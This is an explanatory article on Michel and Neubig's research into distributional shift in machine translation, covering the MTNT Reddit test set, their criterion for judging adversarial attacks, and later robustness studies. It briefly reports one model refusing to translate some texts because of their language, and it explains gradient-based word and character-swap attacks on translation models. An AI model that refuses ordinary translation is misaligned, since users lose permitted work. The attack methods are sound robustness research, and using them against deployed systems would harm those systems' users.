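# Graham Neubig and Paul Michel on robustness and distributional shift in language processing

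## Distributional shift and the aims of the research

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model processes in use. Such differences are common in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. People write differently in parliament than on a message board, and their vocabulary changes from year to year. Between 2018 and 2022, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig published a series of papers on how language systems fail when the text changes and how to train systems that fail less. Michel was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Neubig led the research group NeuLab and supervised his doctorate.

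Michel is the first author of the three papers at the core of the work. The first, from 2018, introduced MTNT, a test set of noisy Reddit comments for machine translation. The second, from 2019, proposed a rule for deciding when an attack on a translation model exposes a real fault. It was written with Xian Li and Juan Pino of Facebook, where Michel had been an intern. In 2021 Michel and Neubig, with Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University, described P-DRO, which trains a model against a second model that looks for the data on which the first does worst. Michel's doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), joined these papers into one programme. A follow-up to P-DRO appeared in 2022. Michel's website, pmichel31415, lists a postdoctoral post in Paris and then a job as a research scientist at DeepMind.

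### Translation models and how researchers scored them

Translation was the test case for the papers of 2018 and 2019. Neubig (2017) describes the technology of that period in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*. Given a source sentence $F$, a translation model assigns a probability $P(E \mid F; \theta)$ to every possible target sentence $E$, and translating means searching for the most probable one. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are numbers that training adjusts using parallel corpora, which are collections of sentences paired with their translations.

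A neural translation model has two networks. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step, the decoder uses the encoded source and the words it has already written to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It stops when it produces an end-of-sentence symbol. The basic design has no step for rejecting an input, so a misspelled or unknown source word still yields some vector and the decoder still writes something.

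Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples from the new setting. A developer can fine-tune a news translation model on a thousand translated Reddit comments in far less time than training a new model would take.

The usual score for a translation in 2018 was BLEU, which compares the model's output with a human reference translation. It measures what share of the output's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. Scores range from 0 to 100. Because only exact matches count, a wrong word can score higher than a synonym. If the reference is "he ate an apple", then "he consumed an apple" and "he ate an orange" each share three of their four words with it, but the first shares only one of its three two-word runs, while the second shares two. Over a test set of a thousand sentences,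 such distortions partly average out.

BLEU has since lost much of its standing. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, compared automatic scores with expert human ratings at WMT, the field's yearly translation conference, and advised researchers in the subtitle to stop using BLEU. Learned scores, which come from neural networks, agreed better with the human raters. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU's ranking of Spanish-to-Esperanto translations had almost no relation to human judgement, though it did moderately well in the opposite direction. BLEU is still used partly because learned scores cover hundreds of languages at best, as *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) points out. Lavie et al. (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation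 Systems*, found that large language models used as judges were strong at ranking whole systems but weaker than reference-based scores on single segments of text. A large gap in BLEU between two models on the same text is still decent evidence that one translates better, though a gap of half a point is not.

Translation models have changed more since 2018 than the scores have. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used large language models for all 23 translation directions of that year's competition. It generates and refines a pool of candidate translations for each passage, then has language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. Michel and Neubig's absolute scores come from an earlier technology, but the problem they posed does not depend on it.

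### What ordinary training promises

A data distribution $p$ gives each pair of an input $x$ and a correct output $y$ its probability of turning up. For English-to-French translation, $p$ is high for a common English sentence paired with a good French version and close to zero for a mismatched pair. A loss $\ell_\theta(x, y)$ is a number that grows as the output of the model with parameters $\theta$ departs from $y$. Ideally training would minimize the expected loss over the whole of $p$. Nobody can compute that, because nobody has more than a finite sample, so developers minimize the average over the $n$ training examples they have:

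$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, trains a model by minimizing its average loss on the training set. If the training examples come from a distribution $p$, and there are enough of them given the model's flexibility, this average will be close to the average loss on new examples from $p$. When the test examples come from another distribution $q$, this argument no longer applies, and a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on the examples users provide.

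No training method can fix this for every possible $q$. In a footnote, Michel gives the extreme case of a task with two possible labels, where $q$ swaps them. The inputs look the same, but a model that was always right is now always wrong. Researchers working on robustness therefore have to begin by specifying which shifts a model could reasonably withstand, which Michel treats as an open question in the thesis.

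### Kinds of shift

One way to sort shifts is by which part of the distribution changes. The joint probability of a pair $(x, y)$ factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and in each case either factor can change while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for any given input stays the same. A translation model trained on news articles and then used on social media comments is a rough example. The textbook remedy is to weight each training example by the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, so that inputs rare in training but common in use count for more. This requires an estimate of the ratio, and it doesn't help with inputs that never occur in the training data. Real shifts also seldom change only the inputs. On Reddit, for example, "sub" usually means one of the site's communities, so the word's correct translation changes along with its frequency.

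Label shift is the reverse, in which the proportions of the outputs change but the inputs belonging to each output look the same as before. Michel's example is diagnosing an illness from its symptoms, and he notes in his thesis that methods for label shift are less common in language processing. An example in language would be a filter for abusive comments. Suppose half of its training comments are abusive, and a certain phrase is four times as frequent in abusive comments as in harmless ones. The filter should then estimate an 80 percent chance that a comment with that phrase is abusive. On a forum where one comment in a hundred is abusive, the chance is about 4 percent, and a filter that still uses the old figure will delete many harmless comments.

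In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. For example, two professional translators with different training may follow different conventions for the same sentence. The thesis gives a harder example: words such as "queer", which outsiders have used as an insult and members of the group have reclaimed. Even human annotators have trouble deciding whether a comment is abusive when they don't know who is speaking.

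The fourth kind, sub-population shift, matters most for the later papers. Here the training data is a mixture of groups in certain proportions, and in use the proportions differ:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\, p_k(x,y) \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, p_k(x,y)$$

Each $p_k$ is the distribution of one group, and the weights change from $\alpha_k$ to $\beta_k$. The groups might be dialects, such as the French of France and the French of Canada, which are often mixed in a dataset without its makers noticing. Suppose nine tenths of the sentences are from France, with an average loss of 1, and one tenth are Canadian, with an average loss of 5. The overall average is 1.4, which looks good. If the proportions are reversed, it rises to 4.6, although the model is the same and both dialects were in its training data. ERM gives little weight to reducing the loss on the Canadian sentences,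 because it minimizes the overall average and they are only a tenth of the data.

Michel also sorts shifts by cause, chiefly the passage of time and the way people collect data. Data collection caused one of the best-known failures in the field. To build datasets for natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, researchers paid crowd workers to write contradicting sentences. The workers often just inserted "not" or "never", so models learned to associate negation with contradiction. These models perform poorly on the less common examples in which a negated sentence follows from the first, and a good average score can hide their poor performance on this sub-population.

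### Local shifts, global shifts and the missing distance

The thesis also separates local from global shift, a distinction that cuts across these categories. A shift is local when it is best described as a transformation of individual inputs. For example, swapping two letters in a sentence gives a sample from the new distribution. Typing errors are local, and so are adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, chosen to make the model's output much worse. Moving from news to social media is global, because no simple edit turns a news report into a Reddit comment. Michel concedes that the boundary is loose, since mathematically some transformation can turn any distribution into any other. The distinction is still useful in practice because the two kinds of shift call for different tests.

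One mistranslation shows why Neubig and Michel cared and how hard the sorting can be. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer at a West Bank building site, with a colloquial Arabic greeting. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* reports that Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to Magid's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (2017), police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. They released him after questioning, and Facebook apologized.

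Michel cites the case as a failure caused by dialect, which would mean that the training data had too little text of that kind. This is plausible but unproven. Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) offered several explanations. One suspected that the colloquial form was missing from the software's training texts. Another found a rare dictionary sense of the same verb, "to attack by morning". Others thought the software had confused the word with a similarly spelled verb for slaughtering or hurting, which would point to a weakness with individual letters, much closer to the local kind of shift. Facebook did not identify the cause in its statement.

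The near-match in spelling also illustrates why robustness is harder to define for text than for images. A digital image is a grid of numbers, so the distance between two images can be calculated, and people cannot see the difference if that distance is small enough. Sentences have no such measure. The colloquial greeting differs from "hurt them" by one letter, as Magid reports, while "to be honest" and "tbh" have few letters in common and mean the same thing. The number of altered letters is therefore a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. For images, researchers have worked out many mathematical guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the output. These are hard to apply to text without a way to measure the size of a change.

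Comparing whole bodies of text is even harder. One workaround that the thesis reviews, the proxy A-distance, trains a classifier to tell apart samples from two corpora and converts its error rate $\epsilon$ into a distance, $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it makes no errors. In later comparisons, this distance was a competitive predictor of how far a model's performance will fall in a new domain. It doesn't help determine whether a single altered sentence has kept its meaning.

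### Evaluation, robustness, adaptation

The thesis puts evaluation first because nobody can tell whether a training method has helped without a way to measure the shift. MTNT provides a test for a global shift, from news and parliamentary proceedings to social media, and the 2019 paper provides a criterion for local shifts. Two public competitions on robust translation, in 2019 and 2020, then drew on MTNT. Other researchers led the reports on both, and Michel's main contribution was collecting the Reddit test data.

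The second part of the thesis, on robustness, covers P-DRO and its follow-up. These methods are meant for a developer who has to prepare for a shift before it happens, with no information about what it will be. They use the variety already present in the training data and aim for even performance across its groups, so all of the benchmarks in this part involve sub-population shift. They do not cover Reddit comments if the training data contains nothing like them.

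The third part, which Michel had released only as a preprint, covers adaptation to shifts that nobody anticipated. Fine-tuning a model on new data tends to destroy what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The proposed remedy, the "co-natural gradient", alters each training step so that the model's parameters move less in directions that would change its predictions on the old task. On a sequence of image-recognition tasks, it raised final average accuracy from 31.6 percent with plain fine-tuning to 56.0 percent. When Michel adapted an English-to-French translation model to Reddit text with only 1,000 sentence pairs, the technique preserved more of the original performance and allowed somewhat better results on the new text.

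The gains were less consistent in text classification. Adding the co-natural gradient raised the score of plain fine-tuning from 62.1 to 68.7 percent, but lowered the score of another technique, which keeps some old examples and trains on them again, from 73.6 to 69.4 percent.

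## A test set of noisy Reddit comments for machine translation

Before 2018, researchers usually tested translation models on noisy text by scrambling letters in clean sentences or adding typing errors. Real comments differ from edited text in many more ways, including slang, dropped words, emojis, masked swear words and switches between languages in mid-sentence. Michel and Neubig (2018) published *MTNT* (Machine Translation of Noisy Text), a test set of real Reddit comments with professional translations. It pairs English with French and with Japanese, in both directions.

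### Collecting the comments

The comments come from Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities. For English, Michel and Neubig took comments from the whole site over three days in March 2018. French and Japanese comments are scarcer there, so they collected several months' worth from three French-speaking and five Japanese-speaking communities.

They first removed every comment that contained a link, came from an account with "bot" or "AutoModerator" in its name, or was probably in the wrong language. They judged a comment to be in the wrong language only if an automatic identifier gave another language a probability above 0.5, so comments that mix languages could stay.

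The next steps compared each comment with a large body of clean text, of the kind developers use to train translation models: about 5.9 million sentences for English, 40.9 million for French and 4.2 million for Japanese. An English or French comment had to contain at least one word that never occurs in the clean text. Then a language model, a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is, scored every line of the comment. It had learned from the clean text alone, and it worked on word fragments $w_1, \dots, w_n$, predicting each from the four before it:

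$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_{i-4},\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Dividing by $n$ keeps long lines from scoring low just because they are long. A comment counted as noisy if any of its lines scored below the 1st percentile of the clean sentences, meaning the line was harder to predict than 99 percent of them.

Some of the remaining comments were too strange to translate, such as pictures made of keyboard characters, so Michel and Neubig removed those with the lowest and highest scores. For English they kept comments between the 5th and 70th percentiles, limits they chose by looking at the data. They drew 15,000 comments per language at random and sent them to a translation company, together with the thread titles. The translations varied in quality, so they checked the test material by hand and discarded poor translations, which left about 1,000 sentence pairs per direction. The rest,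 which they checked less closely, became training data, from 5,775 pairs for English to Japanese up to 36,058 for English to French.

### What the filter selects for

This procedure finds text that differs from the clean corpus, which can happen for reasons other than noise. A correctly spelled comment about a video game, for example, will contain unknown names and improbable phrases. The unknown-word test also can't detect a misspelling that is another real word, such as "could of" for "could have" or the French "tant" for "temps". Because a single odd line qualified the whole comment, the procedure also collected many ordinary sentences.

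Using a commercial spell-checker, Michel and Neubig found 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words in the English test sentences, about ten times the 0.21 in newstest2014, a standard news test set. A test set of readers' comments on news sites had 0.62. The English Reddit sentences average about 16 words, so there is roughly one error for every three sentences, and at least about two thirds of the sentences have no spelling errors. The French counts were 4.60 for Reddit and 2.78 for news, both inflated because the checker treated proper names as mistakes.

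### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Michel and Neubig then tested ordinary models of the time. The French models were trained on 2.2 million sentence pairs from parliamentary debates and news commentary. Michel and Neubig fine-tuned each model with one pass through the Reddit training pairs.

| Direction | Cleaner test set (BLEU) | MTNT (BLEU) | MTNT after fine-tuning (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
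| English to French | 33.03 (news discussions) | 21.77 | 29.73 |
| French to English | 30.76 (news discussions) | 23.27 | 30.29 |
| English to Japanese | 14.51 (TED talks) | 9.02 | 12.45 |
| Japanese to English | 13.25 (TED talks) | 6.65 | 9.82 |

Only the last two columns compare scores on the same sentences. BLEU depends on how long the sentences are and how freely the translators worked, so the gap between 33 on one test set and 22 on another doesn't measure exactly how much worse a model did. The Japanese-to-English model was poor on everything, and on unfamiliar input it sometimes just repeated "no, no, no".

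The test set includes the French sentence "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?", which means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" The original model's translation began with "I do not know what is going on in the metro" and ended with "that is a serious matter". After fine-tuning, the output was "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?" The restored question mark and the new contraction bring the style closer to Reddit's, but the meaning is still wrong and nearly the opposite of what the writer meant.

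The sentence is hard to translate even though every word is spelled correctly. "Faire la gueule" is an idiom for sulking, and the subject of the French verb "manquer" is the thing that someone misses, which here is the whole phrase about sulking in the metro.

### Is noise more than a change of domain?

Michel and Neubig argued that translating noisy text is more than domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model to a new topic or style. In a new domain, a word like "sub" needs a different translation. Noisy text also contains many spellings of the same word and omits grammatically necessary words, with no consistent pattern for a model to learn. As evidence, they noted that the tuned models still failed on very noisy sentences.

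This evidence is thin. The models were weak to begin with, the fine-tuning was brief, and any model adapted to a new domain with so little data would keep making mistakes. The sentence about sulking is hard because of its idiom and spoken grammar, which are matters of style.

A better test came in 2019, when the WMT conference held a competition on new Reddit comments collected in the same way. Li, Michel and colleagues report 23 entries from 11 teams in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019). The best French-to-English system reached 47.9 BLEU, compared with 25.6 for Michel and Neubig's untuned model, and professional translators gave its output an average of 85.3 out of 100. One team found that fine-tuning on MTNT added about 8 BLEU points to models like Michel and Neubig's but only a little over 2 to its own stronger model. Much of Michel and Neubig's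 original improvement may therefore have come from repairing a weak model.

The winning team, Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), had the best BLEU score in all four directions. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* also reports scores for a plain version of their model, which had a newer design and far more training data but no adaptation to Reddit. From French to English, it scored 39.1 on the original MTNT test set and 39.3 on news, so the gap had almost vanished. From English to French, it scored 33.1 on MTNT and 40.7 on news. This gap should also be read with caution, because during the competition the team gained 5 points in this direction just by changing their quotation marks and apostrophes to match those in the reference translations.

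Most of their improvement came from cleaning the training data and from domain adaptation. The data included sentence pairs from the web in which the "translation" was a copy of the source or was unrelated to it. A model trained on the unfiltered data left 126 of about 1,000 French test sentences in French and produced unrelated text for 46 others. It translated a sentence about finding a champion as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!" Removing pairs that were in the wrong language or had mismatched lengths raised BLEU from 34.4 to 39.6. They then added back-translation, in which a reverse model translates target-language text into the source language to create extra training pairs.

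The methods aimed at noise itself helped much less. Bérard and colleagues treated capital letters and emojis specially and added realistic misspellings to the training text, with little or no effect on BLEU. They explain that such things are too rare to affect BLEU noticeably, and they counted 5 emojis and 36 unusually capitalized words in the test set. (At Michel and Neubig's rates, either the English or the French test sentences should contain more than 40 emojis, so the two teams must have counted different things.) Li and colleagues were more favourable, judging noise-specific methods necessary for separating the best systems from one another. They attributed the winner's better results on upper-case words to its handling of capitals.

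Noise causes its own kinds of error, as Michel and Neubig claimed. But a team could do very well on MTNT with better data, a better model and ordinary domain adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with Michel and Neubig's view that noisy text needs separate treatment.

### The cost of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on Reddit also risks catastrophic forgetting, and Michel and Neubig did not report their tuned models' scores on news. Bérard and colleagues avoided the problem by training on old and new data together, with a tag on each sentence naming its source. Adding the Reddit data this way raised their French-to-English score on MTNT from 39.1 to 43.1, while the news score fell only from 39.3 to 39.2.

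Tagging requires the old training data. Developers who can't keep it could use Michel's co-natural gradient instead. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters by $-\lambda \nabla L$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on the new text and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The co-natural step is

$$\delta = -\lambda\,[F + \alpha I]^{-1}\,\nabla L$$

Here $F$, the Fisher information, measures how much changing each parameter affects the model's predictions on the old task, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Michel keeps one number per parameter and estimates it from 1,000 old examples, which a developer can do before giving up the data. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the updates to parameters that strongly affect the old task. With a large $\alpha$, the method approaches ordinary fine-tuning. A model that forgets less also tends to learn some later tasks less well. The method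 outperformed plain fine-tuning when Michel used 1,000 Reddit pairs, and again when he adapted an image classifier to bird species with only 200 photographs.

### The 2020 competition and catastrophic errors

*Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the second, broader competition, which drew 59 entries from 11 teams and paired English with German and Japanese. The test texts were Wikipedia editors' comments, new Reddit comments and transcripts of speech. Teams first translated them with no training data from these domains, and could then submit again after training on a small sample.

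Most teams entered the systems they had built for news. Only two tried specifically to make their systems robust, and neither had much success adding artificial noise to the training text. The one team that used the small samples, again Naver Labs, came first or tied for first in BLEU in all four directions it entered. In the blog post *Machine Translation Weekly 60* (2020), a researcher found nothing new in the methods but liked how the organizers had judged the results.

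The organizers asked professional translators to rate each translation from 1 to 5 and to flag "catastrophic errors" in those rated 1 or 2. These were errors that critically changed the meaning, for example by reversing a negation, altering a number, getting a name wrong or introducing an insult. The raters flagged between 36 and 51 percent of the machine translations of the Reddit comments, depending on the system. For the Wikipedia comments, which the organizers had picked for their difficulty, they flagged between 49 and 76 percent.

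These rates are probably too high, because the same raters flagged 16 to 18 percent of the professional human translations of the Reddit comments. Specia and colleagues suspect that some raters marked translations as toxic when they faithfully reproduced an insult in the source, though this would not explain the flags for mistranslated names. The gap between human and machine translations is still large, at 18 percentage points or more. BLEU also predicted human ratings poorly on the 2020 Reddit comments. Its correlation with them was 0.65 for Japanese to English and 0.52 for English to Japanese, compared with at least 0.94 in 2019. From Japanese to English, an online service that tied for first in BLEU got the lowest human rating.

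### Models that became robust without special methods

By 2024, the artificial errors that had broken earlier models did much less harm. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024), Peters and Martins added four kinds of typing error to clean sentences and measured the effect on translation quality with COMET, a learned score on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. On clean English-to-French text, a conventional model from the OPUS project scored 87.7 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 88.8. They then swapped two neighbouring letters in a growing share of the words, and estimated that swaps in every word would lower the OPUS model's score by 71 points and GPT-3.5's by only about 4. Two open models, NLLB and Tower, would lose 22 and 19 points.

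None of the open models was trained specifically for robustness. Size and the number of languages don't explain the difference either, because one multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters degraded almost as much as OPUS, while another of similar size degraded little. Peters and Martins do not determine the cause.

The stronger models also did better on MTNT. From French to English, GPT-3.5 scored 84.7 without fine-tuning, while OPUS scored 80.1, or 81.7 after fine-tuning on Reddit data. On clean text the two models were only 0.2 points apart. Peters and Martins argue that the wider gap on MTNT can't be attributed to noise, because the test set has no corrected versions of the comments. Without them, nobody can compare translations of the same comment with and without its errors, and a low score may be due to slang, subject matter or misspelling.

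They therefore turned to MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, that people had corrected by hand. It has no reference translations, so they used an automatic quality score that doesn't need them. They translated each post in its original and corrected forms and attributed the difference in score to the noise. From English to German, the noise lowered the score by 6.5 points for OPUS and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. This is the most direct evidence that natural noise did real harm to conventional models and that the harm had become small in better models.

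Running a spell-checker before translating improved translations of text with artificial errors but worsened translations of text with natural ones. When at least half of the words contained artificial errors, the better of two correctors raised the OPUS model's COMET score by more than 40 points. On MTNT, both correctors lowered every model's average score by at least a point, apparently because there were few errors to fix and the correctors introduced new ones. A model's score on scrambled letters is therefore a weak guide to how well it will translate Reddit comments, although models that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

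### What counts as a good translation

MTNT's reference translations are noisy too. In *Ask Language Model to Clean Your Noisy Translation Data* (2023), Bolding, Liao and colleagues counted 1.7 spelling and grammar errors per 100 words in the English references, about four times the rate in news. The reference for one French comment opens with "REEEEEEEEE" because the comment does, so a model that produces tidy English loses points. Bolding and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the references without misspellings, emojis, slang or profanity. In the French references, errors fell from 7.1 to 0.6 per 100 words when the model was given both the source and the original reference.

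Whether this is an improvement depends on what the translation is for. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared the stated or implied translation guidelines of four other datasets of user-written text. All four correct spelling, but the most and least tidy agree on only 5 of 12 points, and the four differ over stretched words, capitals and abbreviations. All four keep open profanity, which Bolding and colleagues removed. Nishimwe and colleagues left MTNT out of the comparison because Michel and Neubig had not documented any guidelines. A score on MTNT therefore partly measures whether a model's output matches the habits of the translators that one company hired in 2018.

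When Nishimwe and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-2-9B written rules for handling noisy text, its COMET score on one set of tweets rose by up to 9 points, mostly because it stopped omitting the user names at the start. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused to translate up to 8 percent of the texts in some conditions, often because of their language, which the models of 2018 did not do.

These models could still fail on heavy phonetic spelling. In "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila", the second word is "s'il te plaît" (please) written roughly as it sounds, but Gemma translated it as "stopped", with or without the rules. Results also vary by language. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) tested understanding rather than translation, and found that when models had to recognize what a user wants, realistic typing errors did the most damage in Hindi and the least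 in Turkish. All of these were fairly small open models from 2024 or earlier, and the much larger models in use at the end of 2026 probably make fewer such mistakes.

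## When an attack on a translation model shows a real fault

In an adversarial attack, the tester starts with a clean sentence that has a known translation and changes it, so any fall in quality must come from that change. MTNT doesn't allow this comparison because it has no corrected versions of its comments. But the model may have been right to change its output. If an attack turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", the translation should change, and a low score against the old reference doesn't show a fault in the model.

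Early studies of attacks on translation models mostly looked only at the output. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a rule for telling real faults from legitimate changes in the translation, and a way to score attacks by that rule.

### The criterion and the success score

Neubig and Michel's meaning-preservation criterion requires an attack to preserve the meaning of the input but change the meaning of the translation. A good model should give equivalent translations of equivalent sentences, so an attack that meets this criterion exposes a fault.

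To turn this into a number, let $x$ be the source sentence, $x'$ the attacked version, $y$ the human reference translation and $f$ the model. The function $s$ scores the similarity of two texts in the same language from 0 to 1. Source similarity is $s_{src} = s(x, x')$. The relative target decrease is the share of the original translation's score that the attack destroys:

$$d_{tgt} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y, f(x)) - s(y, f(x'))}{s(y, f(x))}\right)$$

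If a translation scores 0.60 before the attack and 0.45 after it, $d_{tgt}$ is 0.25. Dividing by the original score makes results comparable between languages that models translate well and languages they translate badly. The success of the attack is the sum

$$S = s_{src} + d_{tgt}$$

The input has lost $1 - s_{src}$ of its meaning, so $S$ is above 1 exactly when the output has lost a larger share of its meaning than the input has. Leaving the sentence unchanged gives a source similarity of 1 and a target decrease of 0, for a score of 1, so a real attack must score above 1.

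Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and using the sum only when a single number is needed. This is good advice because the sum can hide a violation of the criterion. An attack with a source similarity of 0.4 and a target decrease of 0.7 scores 1.1, even though it has destroyed most of the input's meaning.

Human raters can supply the similarity scores, but they are slow and expensive. The automatic substitute in most of the experiments is chrF, which compares the character sequences in two texts. If $P$ is the share of the first text's sequences that also occur in the second, and $R$ is the share of the second text's sequences that occur in the first, the version used here is

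$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

which gives $R$ more weight. BLEU treats the misspelling "Puorquoi" as an entirely different word from "Pourquoi", whereas chrF gives credit for the letters they share.

### Three ways to attack a sentence

All three attacks in the 2019 paper need access to the model's parameters. The model represents each word $w_i$ of the input as a vector. The attacker defines a loss $L_{adv}$ that rises as the words of the reference translation become less probable, and computes its gradient with respect to each word vector. The best replacement $w'$, over all positions $i$ in the sentence, is the one that maximizes

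$$(w' - w_i)^\top \nabla_{w_i} L_{adv}$$

The attack estimates how much each replacement would raise the loss, without running the model on every possible sentence. Michel and colleagues made three replacements per sentence.

The unconstrained attack can replace a word with any other word in the vocabulary. It turned "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into "construisant faire cela ?", where the new word means "building". The nearest-neighbour attack chooses only from the ten words whose vectors are closest to the original's, on the assumption that words with close vectors have similar meanings. Here it chose "interrogez" ("interrogate"), so the assumption is only roughly true. The character-swap attack exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word, as in "Puorquoi", and the result must not be in the model's vocabulary. If no swap produces an unknown word, the attack repeats the last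 letter until the word is unknown.

The test models translated talks from French, German and Czech into English. They had two designs: the LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time, and the newer Transformer, which relates all the words to each other directly. Each came in a version that handled whole words and a version that split rare words into fragments. These are the French-to-English averages for two of the four models, with all scores multiplied by 100:

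| Model | Attack | Source similarity | Target decrease | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, whole words | Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.9 |
| LSTM, whole words | Nearest neighbours | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.8 |
| LSTM, whole words | Character swaps | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.2 |
| Transformer, fragments | Unconstrained | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.9 |
| Transformer, fragments | Nearest neighbours | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.2 |
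| Transformer, fragments | Character swaps | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.8 |

In all twelve combinations of model and language, the unconstrained attack damaged the output most, so it would rank first every time if judged by output alone. But it damaged the input about as much, so its score passed 100 in only one combination, at 100.5. Character swaps scored from 102.8 to 110.2 across the combinations, while nearest neighbours never reached 100.

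Character swaps had an unfair advantage against the whole-word models because those models replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol, so the attack in effect deletes the word. Against the LSTM that uses word fragments, the French-to-English damage was 19.75, down from 23.60, but the attack still succeeded by this measure.

### How well chrF tracks meaning

These results depend on how well chrF measures similarity in meaning, so Michel and colleagues compared it with human ratings. They took 900 pairs of original and attacked French sentences, 300 from each attack, and 1,200 pairs of English sentences, each with a reference and a model translation. Two people rated each pair from 0, for completely different or meaningless, to 5, for the same meaning in well-formed language. If they disagreed, a third person decided. A pair with the same meaning but unnatural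 wording got a 4, so the meaning of a sentence with typing errors could still count as preserved.

On the French pairs, chrF had a correlation of 0.586 with the ratings, compared with 0.415 for BLEU and 0.440 for METEOR, an older score that recognizes synonyms and word stems. On the English pairs, the correlations were 0.497 for chrF, 0.357 for BLEU and 0.478 for METEOR, and chrF's lead over METEOR was not statistically significant.

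chrF was the best of the three, but these are moderate correlations. A correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in the French ratings, and 0.497 means about a quarter. The breakdown by attack is more worrying. The correlation was 0.599 for unconstrained attacks and 0.606 for nearest neighbours, but only 0.383 for character swaps, the one attack that consistently succeeded. Part of this may be an artefact, since correlations shrink when nearly all the ratings are similar, and most people can read through a few swapped letters. Even so, chrF was least informative exactly where the main result depends on it.

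Michel and colleagues also report that 90 percent of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. Pairs with different meanings can also score above 78, so it isn't a safe threshold. For example, a long sentence would easily score above 78 against a copy with one word changed to its opposite.

In one of the paper's examples, the score is wrong for both the source and the translation. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969." to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969.", which a French reader would understand at once, but the source similarity was only 54.46 because the sentence is so short. The model's translation went from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969.", losing the month. The target decrease was still zero, apparently because the reference was "This is from July, 1969." and the damaged output gained as much from matching "This is" as it lost by dropping "July". The paper lists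 this attack as unsuccessful, although it succeeded by the criterion itself.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked sentences to the training data, paired with the original translations. The loss for each example becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell_\theta(x, y) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x', y)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model sees only attacked sentences. Earlier work had suggested that such training makes models worse on clean text. Michel and colleagues suspected that attacks which change the meaning were to blame, because they teach the model to translate "building do this?" as "Why do this?"

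Their results for the whole-word LSTM fit this explanation. At full strength, training on unconstrained attacks lowered its clean French-to-English chrF from 55.67 to 53.39, while training on character swaps left it at 55.60. Training on character swaps also reduced the damage done by character-swap attacks from 23.60 to 15.72, while unconstrained training raised it to 25.67. At half strength, the clean scores hardly differed, and training on character swaps still reduced the damage to 16.08.

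This supports the criterion as a guide to choosing training data. It is weaker evidence that the training works as a defence, because Michel and colleagues tested the trained models only against character swaps, which one of the models had been trained on. That model may just have learned to guess a missing word from its context, which wouldn't help against a misleading real word.

Better models have since made this particular attack less important, as Peters and Martins found with random letter swaps, though an attacker who picks the most damaging words could presumably do more harm than random swaps. Smaller models are still vulnerable. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on typos that imitated slips on each language's keyboard. The typos lowered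 performance in translation and the other tasks, and they hurt translation into English more than translation out of it.

### Attacks that change the meaning

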